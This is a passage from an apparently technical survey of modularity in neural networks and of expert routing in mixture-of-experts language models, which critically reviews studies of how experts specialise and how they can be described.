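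The networks could represent the ideal assignment, so the failure came from training. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of linear modules, likewise stresses that a modular architecture doesn't guarantee that its modules will specialise. But Mittal and colleagues didn't tune their training settings or add a penalty for using modules unequally, which designers of mixture-of-experts language models often include. Their results therefore apply to modules trained only to reduce error on the task.

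### How little communication is enough to blur two modules

In Mittal and colleagues' networks, every module received the whole input. Giving each module its own input should make specialisation much easier. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, each given a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each module could identify its own digit and send the other module only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

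Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. They measured structural separation by $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected in a randomly connected network. For two equal modules,

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

so the maximum is 0.5.

| Connections in each direction | $Q$ |
|---|---|
| 625 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.25 |
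| 69 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.498 |

They then measured functional specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from a module's activations, ablated one module to see which digit became harder to read, and checked how a module's activations changed when only one of the digits changed. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when $Q$ was above 0.4, a value that network science usually takes to indicate a very modular network. They rose sharply only when $Q$ was close to its maximum. The 69 connections can carry much more than one bit, so each module can receive a good deal of information about the other's digit.

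The modules specialised more when resources were scarce. When they received separate inputs, the number of connections between them mattered most. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, because a module specialised only if it was too small to recognise both digits by itself. The modules didn't specialise when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave a lot of information about the other. They specialised more when they had to recognise letters from two separate sets.

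These measures missed one division of labour. In some networks, each module produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often one module made most of the decisions while the other supplied information. A person could easily describe these two roles, but the deciding module had information about both digits, so the measures classed it as unspecialised.

A module's specialisation could also change while it processed a single input. When Béna and Goodman showed the networks the digits at different times, both modules represented the first digit until the second appeared. Each then specialised in its own digit, but in densely connected networks this specialisation soon faded as the modules exchanged information. A label such as "the module for the left digit" would therefore be accurate at only some time steps.

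### Learning the same operation twice

Modules can also form without branches, as sets of weights that do a particular job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for these modules by freezing a trained network's weights and learning a mask that keeps or removes each one. They train the mask to preserve performance on one subtask, with a penalty that pushes it to remove every weight the subtask doesn't need.

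Researchers trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, as instructed in the input. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, so the networks partly separated them. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition in a simple feedforward network and instructed it to multiply, it tended to add instead.

Next they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. An efficient network could send both pairs through the same adder. In the feedforward network, the masks had these effects:

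| Weights kept | Accuracy on the first sum | Accuracy on the second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |

The 1% in the middle row would occur even with a shared adder, because the mask also removes the second pair's input and output weights. The last row is better evidence of separate adders, because if the sums shared one, removing the weights needed for the first would have ruined the second as well. The separation was even cleaner in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, where the two accuracies in that row were 2% and 100%. Each half of these networks has a simple description, but the networks have learned addition twice.

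Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse modules because reuse requires routing data from different places to the same weights in the same format. Ordinary weights must route and transform the data at the same time, and training seldom finds weights that do both. Weight sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation.

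Image classifiers also had weights that mattered almost exclusively for one class. When the researchers removed the weights for "airplane", the classifier mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. A module found this way is named after the subtask the researchers chose, but the errors suggest that these weights helped distinguish airplanes from other things against blue backgrounds, which isn't the same as detecting airplanes.

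### Clusters of neurons without names

One can also look for modules without choosing a subtask first. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph, in which the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. An algorithm then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. The quality of the division is

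$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. Dividing n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of link strength that leaves a cluster. If neurons were assigned to ten equal clusters at random, this share would be about 90%.

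Filan and colleagues trained small image classifiers, removed 90% of their weights, and compared each network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. With ten clusters, the average share of link strength leaving a cluster was:

| Training data | Dropout | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 71% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 67% | 74% |
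| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% |

Of the 40 trained networks, 39 were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, which is a statistically very strong result. But about two thirds of each cluster's link strength goes to other clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and reports that five of ten networks trained on small colour photographs were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

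Even a well-separated cluster may have no simple description, because clusterability depends only on the strength of connections. A neuron that computes $x+y$ and one that computes $x-y$ have the same absolute weights, so they look identical in the graph, even though one might measure total brightness and the other detect an edge. Neurons may also share many connections because they use the same inputs for several unrelated purposes. Csordás and colleagues add that different functions can use the same neurons through different weights, in which case grouping neurons can't separate the functions.

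Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as *important* if removing it damaged the network's performance, and as *coherent* if its neurons responded to the same features of the input. Unusually many of the groups were important, though they weren't always more important than random groups on average. They were reliably more coherent than random groups, but not with respect to the class of the image, so what the neurons in a cluster share usually isn't a category such as "dog". Neither measure shows whether a person could say what the shared property is, which Hod and colleagues acknowledge would require human judgement.

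*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, into 10 to 20 modules and reports that all of them correspond to functions people recognise. But the modules' names come from a language model's summaries of texts that strongly activate each one, and this method has the same drawback here as when it is used to describe single neurons.

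### Modules that don't consist of separate neurons

Two functions can also be separate even if every neuron contributes to both. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from psychology and neuroscience and looked for a double dissociation, where removing one part of the activations damages task A but not task B, and removing another part damages B but not A. They compared a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with a task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

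The parts they removed were sets of neurons, perpendicular subspaces found by rotating the activations, or subspaces found by a more general linear map. Higher scores mean a cleaner dissociation:

| Neurons' activation function | Sets of neurons | After rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function centred on zero. A likely reason for the difference is that a strongly negative input switches a softplus neuron off and makes it insensitive to small changes, so the neuron can be inactive throughout a task. A tanh neuron outputs zero only when its input is zero, where it is most sensitive to small changes.

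In the tanh network, the tasks would look thoroughly mixed to someone studying one neuron at a time, but they are partly separable in other directions. The separation is still weaker than in the softplus network, and these two tasks were chosen because they share no computation. The subspaces also get their names from the method, which trains each one to contain enough information for a task the researchers have already named. Everything unrelated to the two tasks goes into a third, unlabelled subspace.

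## What decides which expert a token goes to in mixture-of-experts models

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, networks that had to divide a task among modules left some modules unused and rarely gave each one its own rule. Mixture-of-experts layers pose the same problem inside many large language models, where a router has to divide the tokens among experts, which are usually small feedforward networks. Researchers can record every choice the router makes, so they can try to describe an expert by collecting the tokens that reach it and looking for what those tokens have in common. Some teams that did this found experts for punctuation or particular words, while others found experts for particular kinds of text.

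### From hidden state to expert

The router's input is the token's hidden state $h$, the activation vector at that token's position. It depends on the token itself and also on the text before it, because attention heads have already copied in information from earlier tokens. The router has a weight vector $p_e$ for each expert $e$. For each token, the layer goes through these steps:

1. The router computes a score for every expert, $g_e=p_e\cdot h$.
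2. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. The softmax function turns these $k$ scores into weights $s_e$.
4. Each chosen expert $F_e$ processes the hidden state, and the layer outputs the weighted sum $\sum_e s_e F_e(h)$.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes this version for Mixtral, a model with 8 experts per layer, 2 of which process each token. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k=2$, the first two process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing.

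Because each score is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state $h$, the router can't combine information in complicated ways. It ranks expert 1 above expert 2 whenever $(p_1-p_2)\cdot h$ is positive, so a flat boundary separates the hidden states where expert 1 ranks higher from those where expert 2 does. The topic of a text can affect the choice only if earlier layers have represented it in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

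### How experts come to differ

Experts, like neurons and attention heads, start out slightly different because their initial weights are random, and routing then amplifies the differences. A token trains only the experts that process it, since the others contribute nothing to the prediction. If one expert happens to have slightly higher routing scores for commas, it receives more commas and gets better at processing them, so training raises those scores further.

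The same feedback can also favour one expert on every input. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a mixture-of-experts model trained without any countermeasure. Initially, the router in the first layer sent every token to the same expert. It later used a second one, but the rest remained "dead weights" that took up memory.

The usual countermeasure is a load-balancing penalty. For $E$ experts, it is

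$$L=E\sum_e f_e P_e ,$$

where $f_e$ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the share of the router's total probability that it gives to that expert. With four experts, one expert per token, and $P_e$ equal to $f_e$, the penalty takes these values:

| Share of tokens for each expert | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.08 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 |

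Muennighoff and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.01 and added it to the ordinary loss. Within a few billion tokens of training, the model with the penalty predicted text better than the one without it.

The penalty controls how many tokens each expert gets but not which ones. If half the text is about medicine and half about law, two experts could take one subject each or share both equally, and the penalty would be 1 either way. But if a batch contains only medical text, dividing the experts by subject gives a penalty of 2, so training pushes medical tokens towards both experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that small batches therefore discourage specialisation by subject, because a single text usually stays on one subject. So batch size may partly determine whether an expert can be described by subject. *DEMix Layers* (2021) avoids the problem by using document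 labels instead of a learned router, so that each expert trains on one domain.

Routing settles early in training. Up to about 60% of the OLMoE router's choices matched those of the finished model after 1% of training, and up to about 80% did after 40%, compared with 12.5% for random choices. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, also saw routing settle early and stay the same even when they changed the mix of training data and the training objective. They suggest that once an expert has adapted to a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the loss, so training sends it back. Early in training, a model has probably learned little about context, which may be one reason experts specialise in simple properties of tokens.

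### Experts for punctuation and particular words

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph and colleagues (2022) studied a transformer with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Some encoder experts mainly processed punctuation, while others mainly processed verbs, proper names, numbers, or conjunctions and articles (words like "the"). They found no such specialisation in the decoder. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes specialisation in words like "the" as "shallow" and calls for more careful work. The published examples are the most striking ones, so they don't show how many experts can be described as simply.

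Jiang and colleagues found little sign that Mixtral's experts specialise in subjects such as biology or philosophy, although they had expected that some might. At the first, middle and last layers, the router distributed tokens among the experts in almost the same way for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. Routing did follow the form of the text in some cases. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and indentation always did, especially in the first and last layers.

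Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5% by chance. Consecutive tokens are usually different, so token identity alone is unlikely to explain this, and their shared context probably plays a part.

Xue and colleagues found a stronger link between experts and individual tokens in OpenMoE, a model with 32 experts per layer. Its experts specialised little by domain or programming language, and somewhat more by human language. But each token they examined went mostly to a few fixed experts whatever the context, which they call context-independent specialisation. For example, "ed" went mostly to the same few experts, although it occurs in many words, such as "preferred" and "led".

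Similar tokens also clustered in the same expert. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the most common tokens for expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" were among the most common for expert 31. "Auxiliary verbs" would still be a poor description of either expert's list, because the list for expert 30 also includes commas, line breaks and "the", and both lists include "ed", "ing" and "s".

An expert that specialises in certain tokens can look as if it specialises in a subject, or in nothing at all. Suppose one expert processes all equals signs and line breaks, which make up 20% of code but 2% of novels. Comparing how much of each kind of text it processes would make it look like a code expert. Xue and colleagues give this explanation for expert 21, which processed a large share of code and mathematics. Now suppose another expert processes all articles, such as "the" and "a", which make up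 about the same share of every kind of text. It is just as specialised, but the same comparison would show no preference.

### Evidence for specialisation by subject

OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so random routing would send each expert 12.5% of the tokens from any kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that many experts processed far more or far less than this. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all tokens from scientific papers on arXiv. The shares were much more even for general web text. In Mixtral, they found that all experts stayed close to the share expected from random routing.

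They also measured how often each token had a given expert as its first choice. These are some results from one of the middle layers:

| Expert | Some tokens that nearly always or mostly went to it |
|---|---|
| 7 | "Jesus", "God", "Quran", "Holy" |
| 43 | "Armenian", "Iraq", "Singapore", "Egypt" |
| 3 | "brother", "daughter", "husband", "Daisy" |
| 37 | "Sunday", "Christmas", "Olympic", "rugby" |
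| 0 | "pills", "login", "Essay", "password" |

The measure shows where a token goes, not what an expert mostly receives, so the obvious labels that several rows suggest, such as religion or family, may not describe most of an expert's tokens. If all 100 occurrences of "Jesus" go to an expert that processes 10,000 tokens, they make up only 1% of what it processes. The label "religion" would predict where "Jesus" goes, but the other 99% of the expert's tokens could be about anything.

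Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialisation by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each domain has its own typical words. An expert for measurement terms, for instance, was active on arXiv papers but rarely on books. Vocabulary doesn't seem to explain all specialisation by domain, though. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the neurons inside experts, reports that differences between domains largely persist on tokens that all domains share.

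DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has also reported that different kinds of text use different experts in its V3 model, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) recount in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. DeepSeek removed the most-used experts to measure how much performance fell, and treated a larger drop as a sign of better specialisation. A larger drop does show that other experts can't easily replace the missing ones, but not that the experts divide the work by subject. Xue and colleagues examined an earlier model, DeepSeek-MoE, and found that it routed by token much as OpenMoE did.

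Context can matter more when experts are very small. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts used for the same token differed depending on the token's meaning in context. But these were rank-1 experts, which can each write in only one direction, so they are more like single neurons than like the experts in OLMoE or Mixtral.

### Why similar hidden states go to similar experts

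Wang and colleagues argue that expert specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states. Their first proposition follows from the router being linear. Let $P$ be the matrix of router weights, with one row per expert, and let $\Pi$ be a projection that keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary. For two tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert .$$

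The left side is the difference between the two tokens' scores. On the right, $\lVert P\Pi\rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a difference along the main directions, and the last term covers the remaining directions, which usually contribute little. So if two hidden states are nearly the same, each expert's scores for them must also be nearly the same.

Tokens with different hidden states can still get similar router scores. Mixtral's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates and its router computes 8 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without affecting any score. In five models, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states had either similar or different scores. The second finding conflicts with the claim in their abstract that similar hidden states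 are "necessary" as well as sufficient to explain similar expert use.

Similar scores can also lead to different experts. If two experts score 1.01 and 1.00, a tiny change can reverse their order. When Wang and colleagues kept only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. So in a model that uses eight experts per token, some choices may depend on differences too small to appear in any short description.

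Their second proposition, on load balancing, assumes that each hidden state is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all tokens share and a part $\xi_i$ that differs between tokens and averages to zero. A router that nearly minimises a simplified balancing penalty must then give $\mu$ about the same score for every expert, so the shared part has little effect on which experts the router chooses.

Suppose the part that tokens A and B share adds 3 to expert 1's score and nothing to expert 2's. Token A's own part adds 1 to expert 1's score, and token B's adds 1 to expert 2's. The scores are (4, 0) for A and (3, 1) for B, so both tokens go to expert 1. If the shared part instead adds 1.5 to each expert's score, the totals are (2.5, 1.5) for A and (1.5, 2.5) for B, so each expert gets one token.

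This would explain Qiu and colleagues' 2025 observation that models balanced over small batches can lose their specialisation. In a batch of medical text, the tokens share a subject, so balancing trains the router to ignore it. But the proof assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. A router that ignored its input completely would also satisfy the condition, so the proposition doesn't show which differences between tokens the router will use.

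Evidence from trained models suggests that a balancing penalty reduces the influence on routing of what hidden states have in common. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with such a penalty, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but what they shared had less and less effect on the router's choices. Wang and colleagues saw no such suppression in two models trained without the penalty. However, those models also used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. In one of them, hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

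The first proposition holds for any linear router, even one with random weights. It explains why an expert's inputs resemble one another in the model's internal representation, but not which differences the router's weights use to separate tokens. Routing can also shape the hidden states. In *Self-Routing* (2026), the router has no weights, and certain coordinates of the hidden state serve as the experts' scores. Experts in that model still received distinctive groups of tokens, such as punctuation, function words and numbers. Earlier layers must have learned to write the routing information into those coordinates.

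### Three results that are hard to explain in human terms

Wang and colleagues took 60 language models' solutions to 30 math competition problems and ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two of these sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 40 experts with 30 in common overlap by 30/50, or 60%.

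The experts used for different authors' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%. This overlap was no higher than for one author's solutions to different problems, and well below that for two solutions by one author to the same problem. So the author's way of writing affects expert use about as much as the problem does, whereas a reader who saw a label such as "geometry expert" would expect the problem to matter more. Routing by token could produce this result, though, because different models may word the same argument differently.

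Wang and colleagues gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain or the language to answer in. The model used nearly the same experts while processing both prompts, which isn't very surprising, since the prompts in a pair probably shared much of their wording. Once it began to answer, expert use diverged sharply for some pairs but not for others, and nothing in the prompts predicted which pairs would diverge. A description of an expert based only on prompts may therefore fail when the model writes.

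The third and strangest result is that gpt-oss-20b's deeper layers used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. In each of the last two layers, Wang and colleagues then kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were most active on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts did matter.

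They suspect that this happens because gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same formatting, and its last layers are already preparing to produce it. Removing the formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and a model that wasn't trained to reason before answering didn't show it, so the effect may be limited to certain models. Even so, an expert's inputs can reflect what the model is about to write instead of the text it is processing. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that routing in OLMoE's later layers follows the predicted next token more closely than the current one.

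### Whether training explains the disagreement

Wang and colleagues believe that Xue and colleagues found context-independent routing because they hadn't trained OpenMoE for long enough. In the first layer, gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to similar experts in everyday and programming contexts, but in later layers the two contexts shared fewer experts. This shows that context can affect routing, but the example covers only one word in one model, and Wang and colleagues don't test the effect of longer training.

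*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) reports that the OpenMoE and OLMoE studies both found that a token often goes to the same expert regardless of context. OpenMoE was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and OLMoE on 5 trillion, so longer training evidently didn't remove the pattern. This is what one would expect if routing settles as early as Xue and colleagues report.

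Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, tested the claim in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token. They had it write 851 complete sorting programs and compared the experts used at corresponding positions. Converted from their overlap scores, the approximate numbers of shared experts out of 8 are:

| Layer (counting from 0) | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
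|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 38 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. The token is clearly the strongest influence, but context also matters, since the same token shares fewer experts across different programs. Different tokens also share more experts in the middle layers than in the earliest ones. The table probably understates the effect of context, because all the programs answered the same request and their contexts differed less than they would in ordinary text. Still, a recent model also routes strongly by token, so too little training is at best a partial explanation of the OpenMoE result.

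Muennighoff and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all suggest that Mixtral's experts show limited specialisation because the model was upcycled. In upcycling, developers copy the feedforward network of an ordinary trained model to create identical experts, add a new router with random weights, and continue training. The experts begin to differ only because the router sends them different tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the claim that Mixtral was upcycled rests on outside reports, and Xue and colleagues cite a post on X for it.

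Muennighoff and colleagues compared the performance of an upcycled model with that of one trained from scratch, which overtook it after about 600 billion training tokens. The comparison did not cover how the models' experts divided the tokens. More recently, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral paper's comparison of text types and again found little difference in routing between them, so upcycling may not be needed to produce this result.

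The size of the experts is another possible explanation. If the load is balanced, each of Mixtral's 8 experts processes about a quarter of all tokens, while each of OLMoE's 64 processes an eighth. An expert that processes a larger share of tokens is less able to specialise in one subject. To separate this from the effect of upcycling, researchers would need to train two models with the same number and size of experts, one upcycled and one from scratch, and compare their routing.

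## Describing experts by their neurons, feature lists or routes

Most studies of routing describe an expert by the tokens or kinds of text that reach it, and they disagree about what those tokens have in common. Papers from 2026 instead propose describing the narrow task an expert performs, the list of unrelated features it serves, the neurons inside it, or the route a token takes through the experts of several layers.

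### Whether experts contain cleaner neurons

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense models, whose feedforward layers process every token. They used six models of each kind and 58 concepts, such as adverbs, function calls in code, and superscripts in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons in an expert or dense layer whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a classifier on those neurons alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds) and has a maximum of 1.

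The experts often did almost as well with a single neuron as with many, while the dense models did much worse with just one. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

However, their procedure favours the experts. For each concept, they report the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of a mixture-of-experts model, and they test each expert only on the tokens routed to it.

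| Model | Candidates per concept | Average share of tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 100% |
| Mixtral | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 6.25% |

With more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, the best score depends more on luck. Suppose every candidate in OLMo-7B and OLMoE classified 85% of tokens correctly in the long run. With 5,000 tokens per concept and a quarter of them kept for testing, a dense layer has 1,250 test tokens and an average OLMoE expert has about 156. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 87% and the best of the 1,024 experts about 94%. These estimates assume that the best candidate is chosen and scored on the same test tokens, as the paper's description of its method seems to imply.

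Testing only routed tokens can also change the share of examples that have the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have it, a classifier that always outputs "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 when the examples are balanced. Herbst and colleagues balanced the examples before filtering them and don't mention rebalancing them afterwards.

An expert's neurons affect only the tokens routed to it, so it is reasonable to test them on those tokens alone. But a fair comparison would test the dense neurons on the same tokens, and would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. Without these controls, it is hard to say how much of the gap is real. The paper's finding that sparser models have cleaner neurons has the same problem, because the sparser models in the table also have more candidates. Even a perfect result would identify at most 58 clean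 neurons, one per concept, among about a million in OLMoE.

A toy model in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, by Chaudhari and colleagues, provides some independent support. Herbst and colleagues report that superposition in the model decreased as routing became sparser. The likely reason, described by Lasy and colleagues, is that features compete for space only with other features in the same expert. They also point out that the toy model measures how cleanly an expert's weights represent its features, not whether those features belong together. An expert could represent its features cleanly and still have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes.

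### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert with clean neurons and related inputs should have a single describable task. To identify that task, they collected the 40 passages on which an expert made its largest contributions to the residual stream. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the tokens the expert promoted most, and asked it to describe the task in one sentence. A language model then used that sentence to distinguish 10 more of the expert's top passages from 10 top passages of other experts. Most of the hundreds of experts they tested scored above 0.8.

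The sentences describe narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical names, and a third continues the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks rather than acting as subject specialists or simple token processors.

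These labels are based on a tiny part of what an expert does. The team searched 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would process 250,000, so its top 40 passages show only its most extreme activity. Even for those passages, a label can leave out much of what the expert does. One OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". It also completed "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and continued file paths, so only 30% of its held-out passages could be identified from the label.

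The team also tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts by writing new prompts from them. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, which is no better than the 87.5% expected by chance. The test shows that the labels predict some of the router's choices, but it can't show that they are complete, because an expert with ten functions would also respond to prompts written for one of them.

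As their last piece of evidence, Herbst and colleagues compare the tokens each expert promotes with the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and found that experts in late layers looked much more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. Finer groups nearly always increase this measure, since merging groups can only hide differences. The large increase suggests that experts promote sets of tokens narrower than whole subjects, but an expert that promotes unrelated tokens, such as closing brackets and the names of spices, would also produce it.

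### A list of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose that experts really do specialise in several unrelated kinds of input, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. They argue that a layer has to handle far more kinds of input than it has experts, so each expert has to take several. Unrelated kinds interfere less because they rarely occur together, as in the toy models of superposition.

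To find out what an expert serves, they used sparse autoencoder features of the hidden state. They measured how close expert $i$ was to being chosen by the margin

$$m_i=g_i-\tau_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is its router score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat. If two experts process each token and the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, the third expert has a margin of $1.2-1.5=-0.3$. The team estimated how much removing each feature would lower the margin, and gave each expert the features that supported it most on the tokens it received.

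They then sorted short descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled a single domain, its 20 best features should all fall in one group. If they were spread at random over 50 equal groups, the expected number of groups would be

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6 .$$

The actual average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components.

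So experts are more coherent than random collections, but far from having one topic. Predicting a single group is rather strict, though, since a medical expert could have features for anatomy, diseases and drugs, which might fall in three groups. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert, which may have separated related features that several experts share. If the groups were unequal in size, however, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 of them, and the experts' coherence would be even weaker than it looks.

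### What a longer description gains

Lasy and colleagues had a language model turn the 45 best features of each expert into a description, and tested it on 15 passages in which the router chose the expert and 85 in which it didn't. These are the average F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b:

| Basis for predicting the router's choice | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 |
| A list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 |
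| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 |
| A summary of its most frequent pairs of tokens | 0.42 |
| A summary of full passages | 0.42 |
| A summary of 45 features | 0.49 |

The paper emphasises the improvement from 0.30 to 0.49, but much of that comes from letting a language model write and apply a description. The features add about 0.08 compared with the other summaries. With 45 features, precision was only 0.47, so about half of the matches between passages and descriptions were wrong. In OLMoE, the feature summaries scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34.

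Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 here but above 0.8 in their own test, partly because the balance of examples differed. Suppose a label matches 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly matches 20% of the others. With 10 passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.80. With 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, it makes 12 correct matches and 17 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter definition of a match.

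The studies also used different passages. Herbst and colleagues tested passages where an expert writes most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues tested any passage where the router selects it. As with neurons, a label that fits an expert's strongest cases may miss most of the others, so the same expert could have a good one-sentence label by the first test but need a long list by the second.

Lasy and colleagues also varied the length of the list, using 1, 5, 15, 25 or 45 features. The score rose steeply at first and then more slowly, while the description grew steadily longer. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens and improved the score by only about 0.03. At that rate, a description based on 20 features would be about 110 tokens shorter than one based on 45 and would score a little below 0.46, which is still clearly better than a single sentence. But the reader would have to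 check each passage against perhaps a dozen unrelated conditions, which makes it hard to understand what the expert is for.

### Routes through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that single experts respond to unrelated things, and propose describing sequences of experts instead. They recorded which expert ranked first for each token in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, and grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in all nine layers. In many groups, the tokens shared a meaning across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

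Routes can also separate different uses of the same token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different routes when they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or marked a variable's type in Python code. These differences may reflect the surrounding text as well as the colon's function, because colons that mark a type occur only in code.

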